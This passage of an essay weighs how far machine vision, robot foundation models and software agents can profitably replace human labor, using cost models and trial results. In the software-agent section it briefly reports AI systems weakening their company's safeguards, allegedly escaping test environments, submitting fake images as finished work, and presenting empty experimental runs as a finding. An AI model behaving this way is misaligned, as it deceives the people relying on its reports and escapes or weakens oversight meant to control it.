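Full automation would cost one firm less than using only people, but automating 90 percent of the work would cost even less. Automating the last tenth costs $650,000, while people can do it for $200,000. When ten firms share the system, they would together spend $2 million on people for the last tenth, so they automate everything. A firm that spends $400,000 on the visual work would buy nothing, because even the cheapest system costs more.

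Li and colleagues' estimates for the US economy follow the same pattern. If each firm has to build its own systems, 10.8 percent of the pay for visual work is worth automating, 8.4 percent through partial automation and 2.4 percent through full automation. If one supplier serves all the firms in an industry group, the total rises to 96.7 percent. If it serves the whole economy, the total is 99.6 percent, and full automation accounts for 95.8 percent.

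The 10.8 percent is less than half the figure in *Beyond AI Exposure*, even though firms in the newer model can also choose partial automation. Higher assumed costs probably explain most of the difference. For instance, these firms retrain their systems six times a year instead of once.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often cheapest in the long run. Their results support this for firms that build their own systems, but not for firms that share one. Even in industry groups where partial automation is cheapest, the AI does 93 percent of the visual work on average.

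The figures for shared systems are best read as upper limits, because the model spreads the cost of development over all the customers but leaves out the cost of fitting the system into each workplace. Svanberg and colleagues put the share at 88 percent for a single nationwide system but doubted that any supplier could get close to that soon. Sales are slow and expensive, and firms may refuse to share their images. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may also be useless for finding cancer in ultrasound images, though the Labor Department's database groups the two tasks together.

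Li and colleagues estimate that machine vision could profitably take over less than 4 percent of all paid work, even if the whole economy shared systems. Most jobs contain only a little visual work of this kind. Airport security screeners are among the most affected: with systems shared across an industry group, AI could profitably do 24 percent of their work, nearly all of it without human help. For zoologists the figure is 6 percent, all of it through partial automation, because they have to tell so many species apart.

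### Does every task need its own training?

Both studies assume that someone has to fine-tune a model for nearly every task. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, by members of the same team, calls this the "last mile" and argues that ready-made models do not remove the need for it. If that is wrong and a general-purpose model could check flour, weld seams and baggage without further training, most of the development cost would disappear.

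Svanberg and colleagues tested a similar case, assuming that images and computing were free and that a firm needed only a small engineering team, at $165,000 to start and $122,840 a year afterwards. Under these assumptions, the share of vision work worth automating rose from 23 to 49 percent. The bakery's engineering bill over five years would fall by three-quarters, to about $720,000. Its break-even size would fall from about 220 bakers to 55.

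The three-quarters of the cost that disappears fits the extrapolation explanation, because only narrow systems need custom development. The remaining quarter pays people to install the system and keep it working, which fits the friction explanation. If every firm needs even a small team for this, people will keep about half of the vision work.

But perhaps a general model would need no engineers. Suppose the bakery could buy a camera for $2,000 and pay $3,000 a year for a service that its own staff set up by uploading a few photographs. Over five years this would cost about $16,000, much less than the $65,000 of baking time at stake.

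Svanberg and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that general models would replace specialized ones. They expected progress to slow as training costs rose, and they pointed out that the makers of general models never see much of the necessary data. In one of their case studies, a manufacturer wanted software to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. No general model would have learned to recognize those parts in training. The objection about data is weaker if the manufacturer can show the model its catalog along with each photograph.

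Li and colleagues also restricted their analysis to fairly small models, with at most 88 million parameters. They note that very large models would fully automate most tasks in their setting, but exclude these models as unnecessary for simple industrial decisions. That is reasonable for a firm that trains its own model, but model size is much less of an obstacle for a firm that rents a general model and shares the training cost with millions of other users.

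Some evidence suggests that visual training carries over from one task to another. *TuringSpace* (2026) trained a small model on interactive visual puzzles. The model's success rate rose from 1.6 to 33.1 percent, and it also improved on seven other tests it had not trained on. Mezher and Marble found something similar for images of defects. However, a 33 percent success rate is still far too low for most workplaces.

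### How well general models see

Few firms would need to fine-tune anything if the best general models saw as well as people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

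Visual perception questions accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, though the models got most visual questions right. More time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols, so the models' mistakes probably arise when they first interpret the image. The test concentrates on weak spots because Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five models had already answered wrongly.

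Other researchers also find that perception is the main weakness. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), perception errors caused 53 percent of 8,573 failures by 24 models, while abstract reasoning errors caused 5 percent. Counting is especially hard. On 62 percent of the counting questions in *HumanSightBench* (2026), each of the eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra was added failed all three tries.

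But the best models now beat people at some visual tasks. The table compares models with people on *FlowBench* (2026), which tests understanding of the positions of objects in a scene, on *TuringSpace*, and on *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), whose tasks require looking at an image repeatedly. The model scores on *FlowBench* are from GPT-6 Astra, and the others are from the best model tested.

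| Test | Skill | AI | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FlowBench* | Judging which objects are closer or further left | 94.2% | 87.2% |
| *FlowBench* | Judging what lies within a given distance | 85.6% | 71.3% |
| *TuringSpace* | Solving interactive visual puzzles | 74.1% | 94.1% |
| *An Exam for Active Observers* | Counting regions, tracing paths and similar tasks | 10.6% | 96.1% |

The comparisons are rough. People and models answered different questions in *FlowBench*, and *An Exam for Active Observers* dates from July 2026 and covers older models, of which GPT-5.5 scored highest. But the differences between skills are so large that a firm could not assume a model that judges distance well would also count the bottles in a crate correctly.

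These tests also differ from most industrial inspection, where the camera is fixed and the parts look nearly identical. A model that fails at puzzles might do well at inspection, or it might miss a hairline crack that no benchmark includes. The firm would still have to pay for tests on its own parts.

### Why radiologists still have jobs

The best-known forecast that machine vision would replace people was about radiologists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. He went from a prediction about what AI could do to a conclusion about employment without explaining the steps between them.

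Ten years later, demand for radiologists is growing and pay is as high as $571,000, Fortune reported in 2026. *This job has become the ultimate case study*, a news report on the University of Pennsylvania GRASP Lab's website, cites projections that radiology jobs will grow faster than jobs in other fields.

Radiologists spend only a minority of their time on diagnosis, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. The Economist's *AI, radiology and the future of work* argued early on that cheaper scans may lead doctors to order more of them. Suppose reading scans takes 40 percent of a radiologist's time and AI halves the reading time. Each scan then needs 20 percent less of a radiologist's time, and employment stays the same if the number of scans rises by 25 percent.

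In a remark quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Narayanan says he knows of no identified task at which radiologists still beat AI, yet the number of radiologists is growing. He suspects that describing a job as a bundle of tasks is incomplete, and that it seems convincing mainly for jobs we don't know well. If he is right, exposure figures overstate how much of a job AI can take over, because the list of tasks leaves out some of the work.

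The law offers a simpler explanation. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* (Ben West, 2025) gives three reasons why radiology is a poor guide to other work. Patients cannot legally use AI in place of a radiologist, medical providers cannot bill for an AI radiologist, and malpractice insurance does not cover one. West checked a random sample of ten radiology AI products and found none that patients could legally use themselves. Only one had a billing code, and providers could use it only in combination with human labor. Fortune also reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading.

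West also warns against using employment to measure the effect of AI, because the supply of radiologists is artificially limited. If there are too few of them, demand could fall without anyone losing a job, although radiologists' pay should then fall. The high pay that Fortune reports suggests that demand has not fallen.

The commenter titotal objected that patients were never likely to buy diagnoses directly, and that the realistic threat to radiologists is a hospital sending its scans to an AI company. West replied that the deciding factor is whether the user has a license, and cited a stroke-detection product that regulators had authorized only for specialists and others with similar training. Titotal also objected that regulators may forbid AI to work alone because it is not yet good enough, in which case the law partly reflects the limits of the technology. This objection is harder to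 dismiss. West agreed that the products are probably not more clearly safe and effective than eyeglasses, but noted that American law requires an eye exam by a licensed human even for eyeglasses.

Radiology is therefore stronger evidence about adoption in licensed professions than about what employers do when they are free to choose. A general-purpose model would face the same billing rules and liability as today's narrow products, as the friction explanation predicts. Another commenter expected other professions to defend themselves as doctors have. Lawyers and pilots may be able to, but customer support agents and most factory inspectors have no license to protect them.

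## Whether general-purpose robots need less engineering for each task

The two explanations of practitioners' doubt differ most clearly on how much engineering a firm still has to pay for when it gives a general-purpose robot a new task. If that cost is small, robots could enter many workplaces that narrow systems never reached, but if it is nearly as large as before, integrators' experience remains a good guide.

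### A simple cost model

Let F be the engineering cost of automating one task at one workplace with a narrow system, and f the engineering cost that remains with a general-purpose system. A firm that automates N tasks pays:

Narrow systems: N × F

General-purpose system: S + N × f

S is the firm's share of the cost of developing the general-purpose system, which the firm pays as part of the system's price. The general-purpose system is cheaper when N is greater than S / (F − f). The table uses invented figures, with F at $150,000 and S at $200,000.

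| Tasks | Narrow systems | General-purpose, f = $20,000 | General-purpose, f = $120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150,000 | $220,000 | $320,000 |
| 2 | $300,000 | $240,000 | $440,000 |
| 10 | $1,500,000 | $400,000 | $1,400,000 |

With the lower f, the general-purpose system is cheaper from the second task onward. With the higher one, it takes seven tasks.

The size of the smallest task worth automating matters more for employment. Suppose a firm wants to recover its engineering costs within two years. If the engineering costs $150,000, the robot has to save $75,000 of labor a year, or almost two workers who earn $40,000 each. If it costs $20,000, the robot has to save only $10,000 a year, a quarter of one such worker's time, and even automating the bakery's ingredient checks would save that much.

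Under the extrapolation explanation, f must be far below F, while under the friction explanation the two should stay fairly close. Even if f is low, a robot may not be worth buying. It may be too expensive, or it may need constant help and so save no labor, and the model leaves out both the robot's price and the pay of anyone who has to help it.

### How robot foundation models learn

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that learns from many activities before engineers adapt it to a particular one. Its developers usually work in three steps:

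1. They train the model on a broad collection of data, such as video, simulations or recordings of people at work. Engineers call this pretraining.
2. They fine-tune it on examples of the new task, often recorded while a person steers the robot by remote control.
3. They run the robot, see where it fails and add examples of how to recover.

Pretraining might lower f because it gives the robot some ability to adjust to what its cameras show. Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped* attributes the high cost of setup to the need to deliver every part in the same position. An arm that can find a part and correct its grip might work without a feeder and with a simpler fixture.

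There is good evidence that pretraining reduces the number of examples a robot needs to learn a task. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, compared pretrained models with models trained on a single task. The trials were blind and randomized, which is rare in robotics. The pretrained models learned complex new tasks from a fraction of the data. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the pretrained models matched or beat the single-task models on nearly all tasks.

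Robot companies report larger gains. Generalist trained its GEN-1 model on half a million hours of data from people wearing sensors, and says the model needs about one hour of robot data for each new task. The table shows the company's success rates for GEN-1, its previous model, and a version with no pretraining.

| Task | No pretraining | Previous model | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
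| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 does not reach 99 percent on every task the company has tried. In August 2026 it introduced a successor that can perform a short, simple task after a single demonstration, with no further training. According to gmagazine, this worked 59 percent of the time across ten tasks, and brief training on five minutes of data raised that to 83 percent.

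An hour of demonstrations costs very little compared with an F of $150,000, but teaching the robot its movements was only part of F. The rest was spent on grippers, guarding, connections to other machines and acceptance tests, and none of these companies has published what its customers spend on those items.

### Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

The most informative recent test of a humanoid took place in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where the American company Figure had collected no training data. In results published in September 2026, Figure reported that its Figure 03 robot, controlled by a model called Helix 2.5, tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. Figure ran the test itself, but the rules were strict. The robot got no credit for finishing part of a chore, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety, according to *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서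 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a Korean summary of the results (Park, 2026).

| Chore | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Folding four towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Putting away 13 to 15 toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All trials | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the total without pretraining as 9 percent, though its own counts come to 8.3 percent. Both versions had the same design and the same examples of each chore. The only difference was that one was pretrained on Index, a collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, reports that more than 90,000 people contribute to Index each week.

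The robot had practiced all three chores elsewhere, and Figure fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each chore, but the robot got no training in each new home. In an ordinary factory project, the integrator engineers every task again at every site. If a supplier can teach a robot just once how to fold towels and then sell that skill to everyone, the cost of teaching moves from f to S, the shared cost of development. This is the kind of change the extrapolation explanation predicts.

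The amount of data needed to teach a robot a chore has fallen more modestly. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese news report, Helix 2.5 needed half as much data for a chore as the previous version, Helix 02, which had trained in the place where it would work. Figure also found that each doubling of the Index data improved the model's predictions of the robot's next movement by a predictable amount. That suggests more data will help, but the company measured prediction errors, not whether the robot finished its chores.

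A success rate of 56 percent is too low for most customers. If the three chores succeed or fail independently, the robot would finish all of them on only about one evening in six. But the robot is less clumsy than the figure for toys suggests, because putting away all 14 toys in 40 percent of trials requires succeeding with each toy about 94 percent of the time. Small gains in reliability at each step would raise the overall rate a lot. At 99 percent per toy, the robot would clear the room 87 percent of the time.

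The robot is also slow. It needed more than five minutes for four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people. They consider slowness a smaller obstacle than the inability to handle new objects and places, since a robot can work 20 hours a day, or while its owner is out.

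### A motor factory with 20 minutes of data

Factories need much higher reliability than Figure achieved in homes. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reached that reliability on a working production line. The researchers work for Neuromeka, a South Korean robot maker, and tested the system in the company's factory. Two robot arms pushed flexible cables into holes in electric motors, with less than a millimeter to spare, and soldered them in place. Machines did most of the other work on the line, but workers had always done this step by hand.

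The robots learned each part of the job from less than 20 minutes of data. In a run of just over five hours, they made 108 motors, and 322 of the 324 cable connections succeeded. The two failures each took a worker about 47 seconds to repair. The robots needed 159 seconds per motor, compared with 141 for experienced workers. Counting pauses, the robots made about 21 motors an hour, roughly what a worker would make with the ten-minute break that Korean workers get every hour.

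The data were the easiest part of the system, which took more than a year of development and on-site work. Kim and colleagues divided the job into small steps, programmed the predictable movements by hand and used learning only where the parts varied. They built a seat for the motor with a sensor beneath it to detect a stuck cable, and they wrote software that showed the robot only the area around the correct hole. Their safety system, which slowed the robot when people came near, was an uncertified prototype.

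Some of that year went into methods that Neuromeka can use again, so the next station should take less time. Kim and colleagues also tested whether a general model could replace the specialized engineering. They fine-tuned π0.5, a foundation model from the American company Physical Intelligence, on the same small amount of data. It did worse at inserting cables than both their own system and conventional programming. More data might have helped, but the general model did not remove the need for engineers in this test, which supports the friction explanation, at least for precise assembly work.

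The robots had a large effect on labor at this station but a small one across the factory. Before the robots, one operator soldered the motors, ran another machine and tested the finished motors, one after the other. While the robots soldered, the operator could do the other two tasks, loading new parts every 12 to 15 minutes. Kim and colleagues estimate that output per operator at this stage would rise by 81 to 99 percent, so about half as many operators could make the same number of motors. Output of the whole line would rise by only about 5 percent.

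### Trials in car, garment and electronics factories

Other companies have given robots simpler jobs. The figures in the table come from the companies that make or use the robots. Salvador (2026) describes the BMW pilot in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, and Rivière and Denain describe the battery and laundry robots. The garment robot's speed comes from 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成* (2026), and the other garment and electronics figures come from Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026).

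| Company | Task | Result | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW, with Figure 02 | Placing metal parts for welding | 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours | About 50 seconds per part |
| CATL | Plugging connectors into batteries | 99% success | Same as people |
| DYNA Robotics | Folding napkins | 99.4% success over 24 hours | 60% of human speed |
| Aitu | Separating pieces of one type of fabric | 97% success | 20–30% of human efficiency |
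| PIABOT Robotics | Electronics factory work | 2,283 tasks without an error | About 13 seconds per task |

Each of these robots did one narrow job, so the results show that general-purpose machines can be reliable, but not that they are cheap to move to another job. Such robots also present problems that a systems integrator would recognize. BMW put up extra barriers and partitions and improved the plant's 5G network for its pilot. Aitu's robot needs different hands for different steps, and its makers say that a robot trained on one material may struggle with another. A reporter for 潮新闻 who visited a Zeekr car factory found that the humanoids had gone back to the laboratory for adjustments.

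BMW's robot also averaged only about 29 hours of work a week over the ten-month pilot, while the carmaker in Sanneman and colleagues' study demanded round-the-clock operation. In a newer trial at the same plant, humanoids move parts from containers to trolleys. A BMW vice president admitted that they were still slower than people, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. Mercedes and Audi are testing humanoids for similar work. Le Fil Robotique's *Audi teste des robots humanoïdes mobiles* (2026) describes Audi's project as a proof of concept.

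Aitu estimates that its robot could pay for itself in about 18 months at its current efficiency. That is possible only if the robot is cheap. A robot that works 20 hours a day at a quarter of human efficiency does as much as a person in five hours. If a garment worker costs $12,000 a year for an eight-hour day (an invented figure), the robot would save $7,500 a year. For the robot to pay for itself in 18 months, it and its installation could cost no more than $11,250 in total. That limit would be higher if wages were higher or the robot were faster.

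### Robots ordered, robots shipped and robots at work

Announcements about humanoids often involve many more robots than these trials. 潮新闻 reported in June 2026 that the sewing-equipment company Jack Technology had settled an order for 2,000 humanoids, and that the carmaker BYD planned to put more than 20,000 in its factories that year. The Chinese government wants enough capacity to deploy about 10,000 by the end of 2026. These figures are orders, plans and targets rather than counts of robots already doing useful work.

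A delivered robot may be producing training data instead of goods. A center in Cixi, China, has 40 robots that practice factory and household-appliance work in simulated settings. It expects to produce about 90 hours of useful training data a day once it is fully running, or a little over two hours per robot. Counting these robots as 40 replaced workers would greatly overstate job displacement, though their data may make later robots more useful.

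Home robots raise a similar problem. 1X is taking orders for its $20,000 NEO robot, and owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise chores the robot can't handle alone. Salvador points out that any calculation of the robot's cost should include this help. If a remote worker does the chore by controlling the robot, the labor has moved elsewhere without being replaced.

Robots that need human help can still bring large savings if each person can look after several of them. *ROSA* (2026), a paper on running such models for many robots at once, predicts early "robot factories" in which fleets do known tasks and people handle the exceptions. One person could look after ten robots that each need three minutes of help an hour, with half the hour to spare, but at most two robots that each need 30 minutes.

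A firm may also be able to train its robots while they work. In the *Mulligan* (2026) experiments, a person watched a robot practice three tasks, such as threading a nut, and took over when it made a mistake. Together they completed 98 percent of 1,009 attempts, and the robot generally needed less help as it learned. The firm would get finished products during training, which would lower the effective cost of f. But it would save no labor until the person could stop watching every attempt.

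### Cotra and Lee on brains and bodies

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate whether better software will be enough to make robots widely useful. Cotra is the METR researcher whose time-horizon forecast proved too cautious, and Lee is a journalist who has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots. They disagree about when AI and robots could keep themselves running and expand without any human labor, including for mining, chip-making and repairs. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

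Cotra thinks that software limits robots more than hardware does. She argues that companies already build thousands of humanoids a year, and that those machines could do far more with better software. She expects robotics to progress much as AI on computers did. Engineers automated arithmetic and chess with specialized programs, but coding, conversation and essay writing all improved together once developers trained models on a very broad range of text.

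Lee's doubts are about the robots' bodies. He agrees with Brooks that robot hands are far behind human ones, and he stresses durability even more. A person can work for decades, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would be useless to most firms, even with perfect software. He also points to the wheeled delivery robots he wrote about six years earlier, which worked well and needed no breakthrough but spread much more slowly than he had expected, probably because of maintenance costs and thin profits.

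The Helix 2.5 results support Cotra on household chores, because the same body went from 8 to 56 percent with better training. Remote operation offers another test, because if a person steering a robot can do a chore that its software cannot, the body is good enough for that chore. Lee's concern about durability is harder to check, since the trials provide little evidence of how long the robots last. Rivière and Denain put the price of a Figure 03 at $130,000. If the robot lasted only two years, its body alone would cost $65,000 a year, more than many of the workers it might replace.

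Lee also expects specialized machines to remain the better purchase for most tasks. A simple robot may do 90 percent of a job cheaply if someone sets a box of parts beside it. He thinks that over time machines will do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and people will do the rest. Those people have to be on site, even at a mine in Chile that needs them for only 1 percent of its work.

Lee takes this as a reason to think people will remain essential, but most of the workers could still lose their jobs. If machines do 99 percent of a job, output has to rise a hundredfold to employ as many people as before. Small sites would lose a smaller share of their jobs, because a workshop with three machines may still need one person there all day to do a few minutes of work. So displacement could be severe even if Lee is right that full automation is decades away.

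Cotra says she would expect slower progress if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years. Lee says he would expect faster progress if companies produced large numbers of cheap, durable humanoids, even ones with poor hands, because factories could redesign their equipment with bigger knobs.

### Whether specialized machines stay cheaper

Even a humanoid that worked perfectly might be the wrong machine for a factory. Carscoops quotes Ben Armstrong of MIT as saying that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". *Toward deep automation*, an essay on the future of manufacturing, gives the example of a product that takes 1,000 separate motions to assemble. A factory could use 1,000 general-purpose robots, or send the product through a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each make one motion. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot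 and works ten times as fast, the chain produces 1,000 times as much per dollar.

Those ratios are assumptions, and the comparison leaves out the cost of designing the chain. That cost matters little for a product that sells in the millions and a great deal for one that sells in the hundreds. If c is the running cost per part of the specialized machine and g that of the general-purpose robot, the specialized machine is cheaper once the number of parts exceeds:

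(F − f) / (g − c)

With F at $150,000, f at $20,000 and a difference in running costs of 10 cents a part, the threshold is 1.3 million parts. A bottling plant would pass it quickly, but a workshop that makes 5,000 brackets a year never would. General-purpose robots therefore have their best chance in small firms and short production runs, which mostly haven't been automated. Rivière and Denain also mention this possibility, though they add that factories may have few jobs left that depend mainly on dexterity.

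Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) replies that humanoids could still come first, because most equipment is designed for people, and that more efficient machines would replace them later. In its rough calculation, a $100,000 robot works day and night at twice the normal pace, does as much as six workers who earn $40,000 a year each, and pays for itself in about five months. Forethought presents this as a hypothetical, and today's robots are far less capable. A robot at the same price that worked day and night at a quarter of normal speed would save $30,000 a year and take 40 months to pay for itself, not counting setup, repairs or supervision.

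A general model can also control an arm bolted to the floor, so humanoids are not the only alternative to old-fashioned machinery. Policy Gradients expects such arms to win in the long run and compares humanoids to the electric motors that factories installed before they reorganized. AI could also make specialized machines cheaper to design. *Toward deep automation* expects this to matter more than robots that imitate workers, because design is a large part of the cost of a custom production line. F would then fall along with f. Practitioners who dismiss humanoids might be right about them but still underestimate how many jobs cheaper specialized machines could take over.

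## Whether software agents meet the same obstacles

A software agent is a language model that works through the steps of a task on a computer. It needs no workplace equipment beyond what office staff already use, so agents are a good test of whether friction or extrapolation better explains practitioners' doubt.

### Which obstacles disappear on a computer

An invoice on a computer has no physical position, so a software agent needs no fixture or feeder and can open the same file a clerk would. The agent may need only new instructions to handle a new kind of invoice.

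The supply of hardware matters less too, since nobody has to build and ship a machine for each customer. But agents run on AI chips in data centers. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for those chips still exceeds supply, even though the capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

Software agents don't need the fences that keep robots from injuring workers, but they can do damage with whatever access they have. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions two OpenAI agents that weakened the company's own safeguards against bad AI behavior. California has also sued OpenAI, alleging that agents escaped from test environments in at least 80 incidents. A firm has to decide which files, accounts and payments an agent may use, and restricting that access limits the work the agent can do.

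| Obstacle in a factory | Counterpart for a software agent |
|---|---|
| Feeding and holding parts | Almost none |
| Supply of machines | Chips in data centers |
| Safety guarding | Limits on what the agent may open, change or pay for |
| Links to old controls | Access to old software and scattered records |
| Few images of defects | Rare cases that nobody wrote down |
| Rechecking flagged parts | Checking finished work |
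| Certifying the installation | Deciding who answers for mistakes |
| Redesigning the line | Reorganizing jobs around the agent |

The obstacles in the lower rows mostly involve information and responsibility, and computers do not remove them. An accountant who signs a tax return is responsible for it whether a trainee or a software agent prepared it. A commenter on a blog post by the computer scientist Cal Newport described workplaces with a mix of old systems and constantly changing tasks, where workers do not know all the business rules an automated system would need.

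### The Remote Labor Index

The best evidence that agents need little adapting to each task comes from the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test built from 240 projects, most of them from experienced freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

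An agent receives the project's written brief, input files and a list of file formats it may use. Three people then judge whether its work meets the brief as well as the freelancer's does and whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decides. The score is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards. The evaluators' overall judgments agreed 94 percent of the time.

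In October 2025, the best agent passed only 2.5 percent of the projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36 percent, and corrupt or unusable files in 18 percent. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a score of 16.1 percent for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model the company released in November scored 41.3 percent. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 percent.

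For the July test, the Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the company Scale AI, added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. This took engineering, but the same setup served every project, whether it was architecture or video. In the cost model for robots, that work would count as a shared development cost, and the engineering cost of each new task would be close to zero. This supports the extrapolation explanation more clearly than any of the robot trials do.

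But Mazeika and colleagues had already done some of the preparation. They asked freelancers for missing materials, put every project into a common format, and left out work that required talking to a client or cooperating with a team. In an ordinary firm, finding missing files and working out what the client meant are part of the job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index to correlate with real usefulness, but they think its tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole digital job.

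The index also complicates forecasts based on METR's time horizons. 新智元 reports that in fields such as coding, tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, but that this pattern did not hold on the index. A forecaster therefore cannot simply convert a horizon of one work week into a success rate on week-long freelance projects.

### What a 41 percent success rate is worth

A client could let an agent try a project, check the result, and hire a freelancer only if the agent fails. Let a be the cost of the attempt, c the cost of the check, s the agent's chance of success, and H the freelancer's price. The client then pays a + c + (1 − s) × H on average, which is less than H only if:

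a + c < s × H

The table shows the most an attempt and a check could cost together before the client would be better off hiring a freelancer from the start.

| Best agent | Success rate | $200 project | $633 project |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | $5 | $16 |
| July 2026 | 16.1% | $32 | $102 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | $83 | $261 |

In July the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. An attempt that cost the full $150 would not have paid off for either project. With November's success rate, it would pay off for the larger project but not for the smaller one. The last column is probably too favorable to agents, because they may succeed more often on cheap projects. The best agent of October 2025, for example, passed 2.5 percent of the projects, but these made up only 1.2 percent of the total value.

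Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to check the work, which would cost about $10 at $50 an hour, but they could compare it with a freelancer's finished version, which a client would not have. 新智元 reports that when AI judges did the checking instead, they overrated GPT-5.5's work almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and a checker could discover this only by opening the model itself.

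An agent's attempt at a freelance project is likely to get cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. For example, answering PhD-level science exam questions with 75 percent accuracy cost 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. If freelance projects followed the same trend, an attempt that costs $150 now would cost about $12 in a year.

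The price decline slows with time, from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Buyers who need the best model also save less, since Fable 5.2 costs only 20 percent less per unit of text than Fable 5.1. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the best model is not worth its price for many tasks.

A reader of Roodman and Bye's article commented that the price of reliable work, including retries and human approval, should fall much more slowly than the price of an answer. The formula supports this: even if the agent and the checking were free, a client with $200 projects would still pay freelancers an average of $117 per project, because the agent fails 59 percent of the time. A cheaper model would reduce that cost only if it also succeeded more often.

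### Agents inside AI companies

AI companies should be among the easiest places to use agents, because the staff know the models well and much of the work is already in code. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often agents finished the research tasks that its staff gave them without human help. EconoTimes reports these results:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
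|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models might explain only part of the increase. The success rate was 79 percent for watching training runs for problems but 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models, so an average across all tasks would be little help to a manager deciding what to delegate.

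The researchers find the agents valuable. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median researcher's daily use of agents would cost $2,400 at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that agents can replace a good deal of labor even when they fail half the time, provided that experts can easily discard the failures.

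Those experts still have to find the failures. OpenAI's researchers criticized the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". On October 6 the company published manuscripts of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The Rundown AI expects a surge in AI research to bring a similar burden of checking.

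Epoch AI tested agents on its own office work, such as designing charts and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work from an employee. For example, GPT-6 Astra gave the models in a pilot experiment too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the empty runs as an important finding about the models.

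*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that the newest models still fell short of the standard. This is consistent with the large gain on the Remote Labor Index, because Epoch's tasks require agents to gather the context themselves, a step the index's designers had mostly done for them. Part of the difficulty may also be that mistakes are getting subtler. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 almost as good as human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but says its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

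### How far businesses have gone

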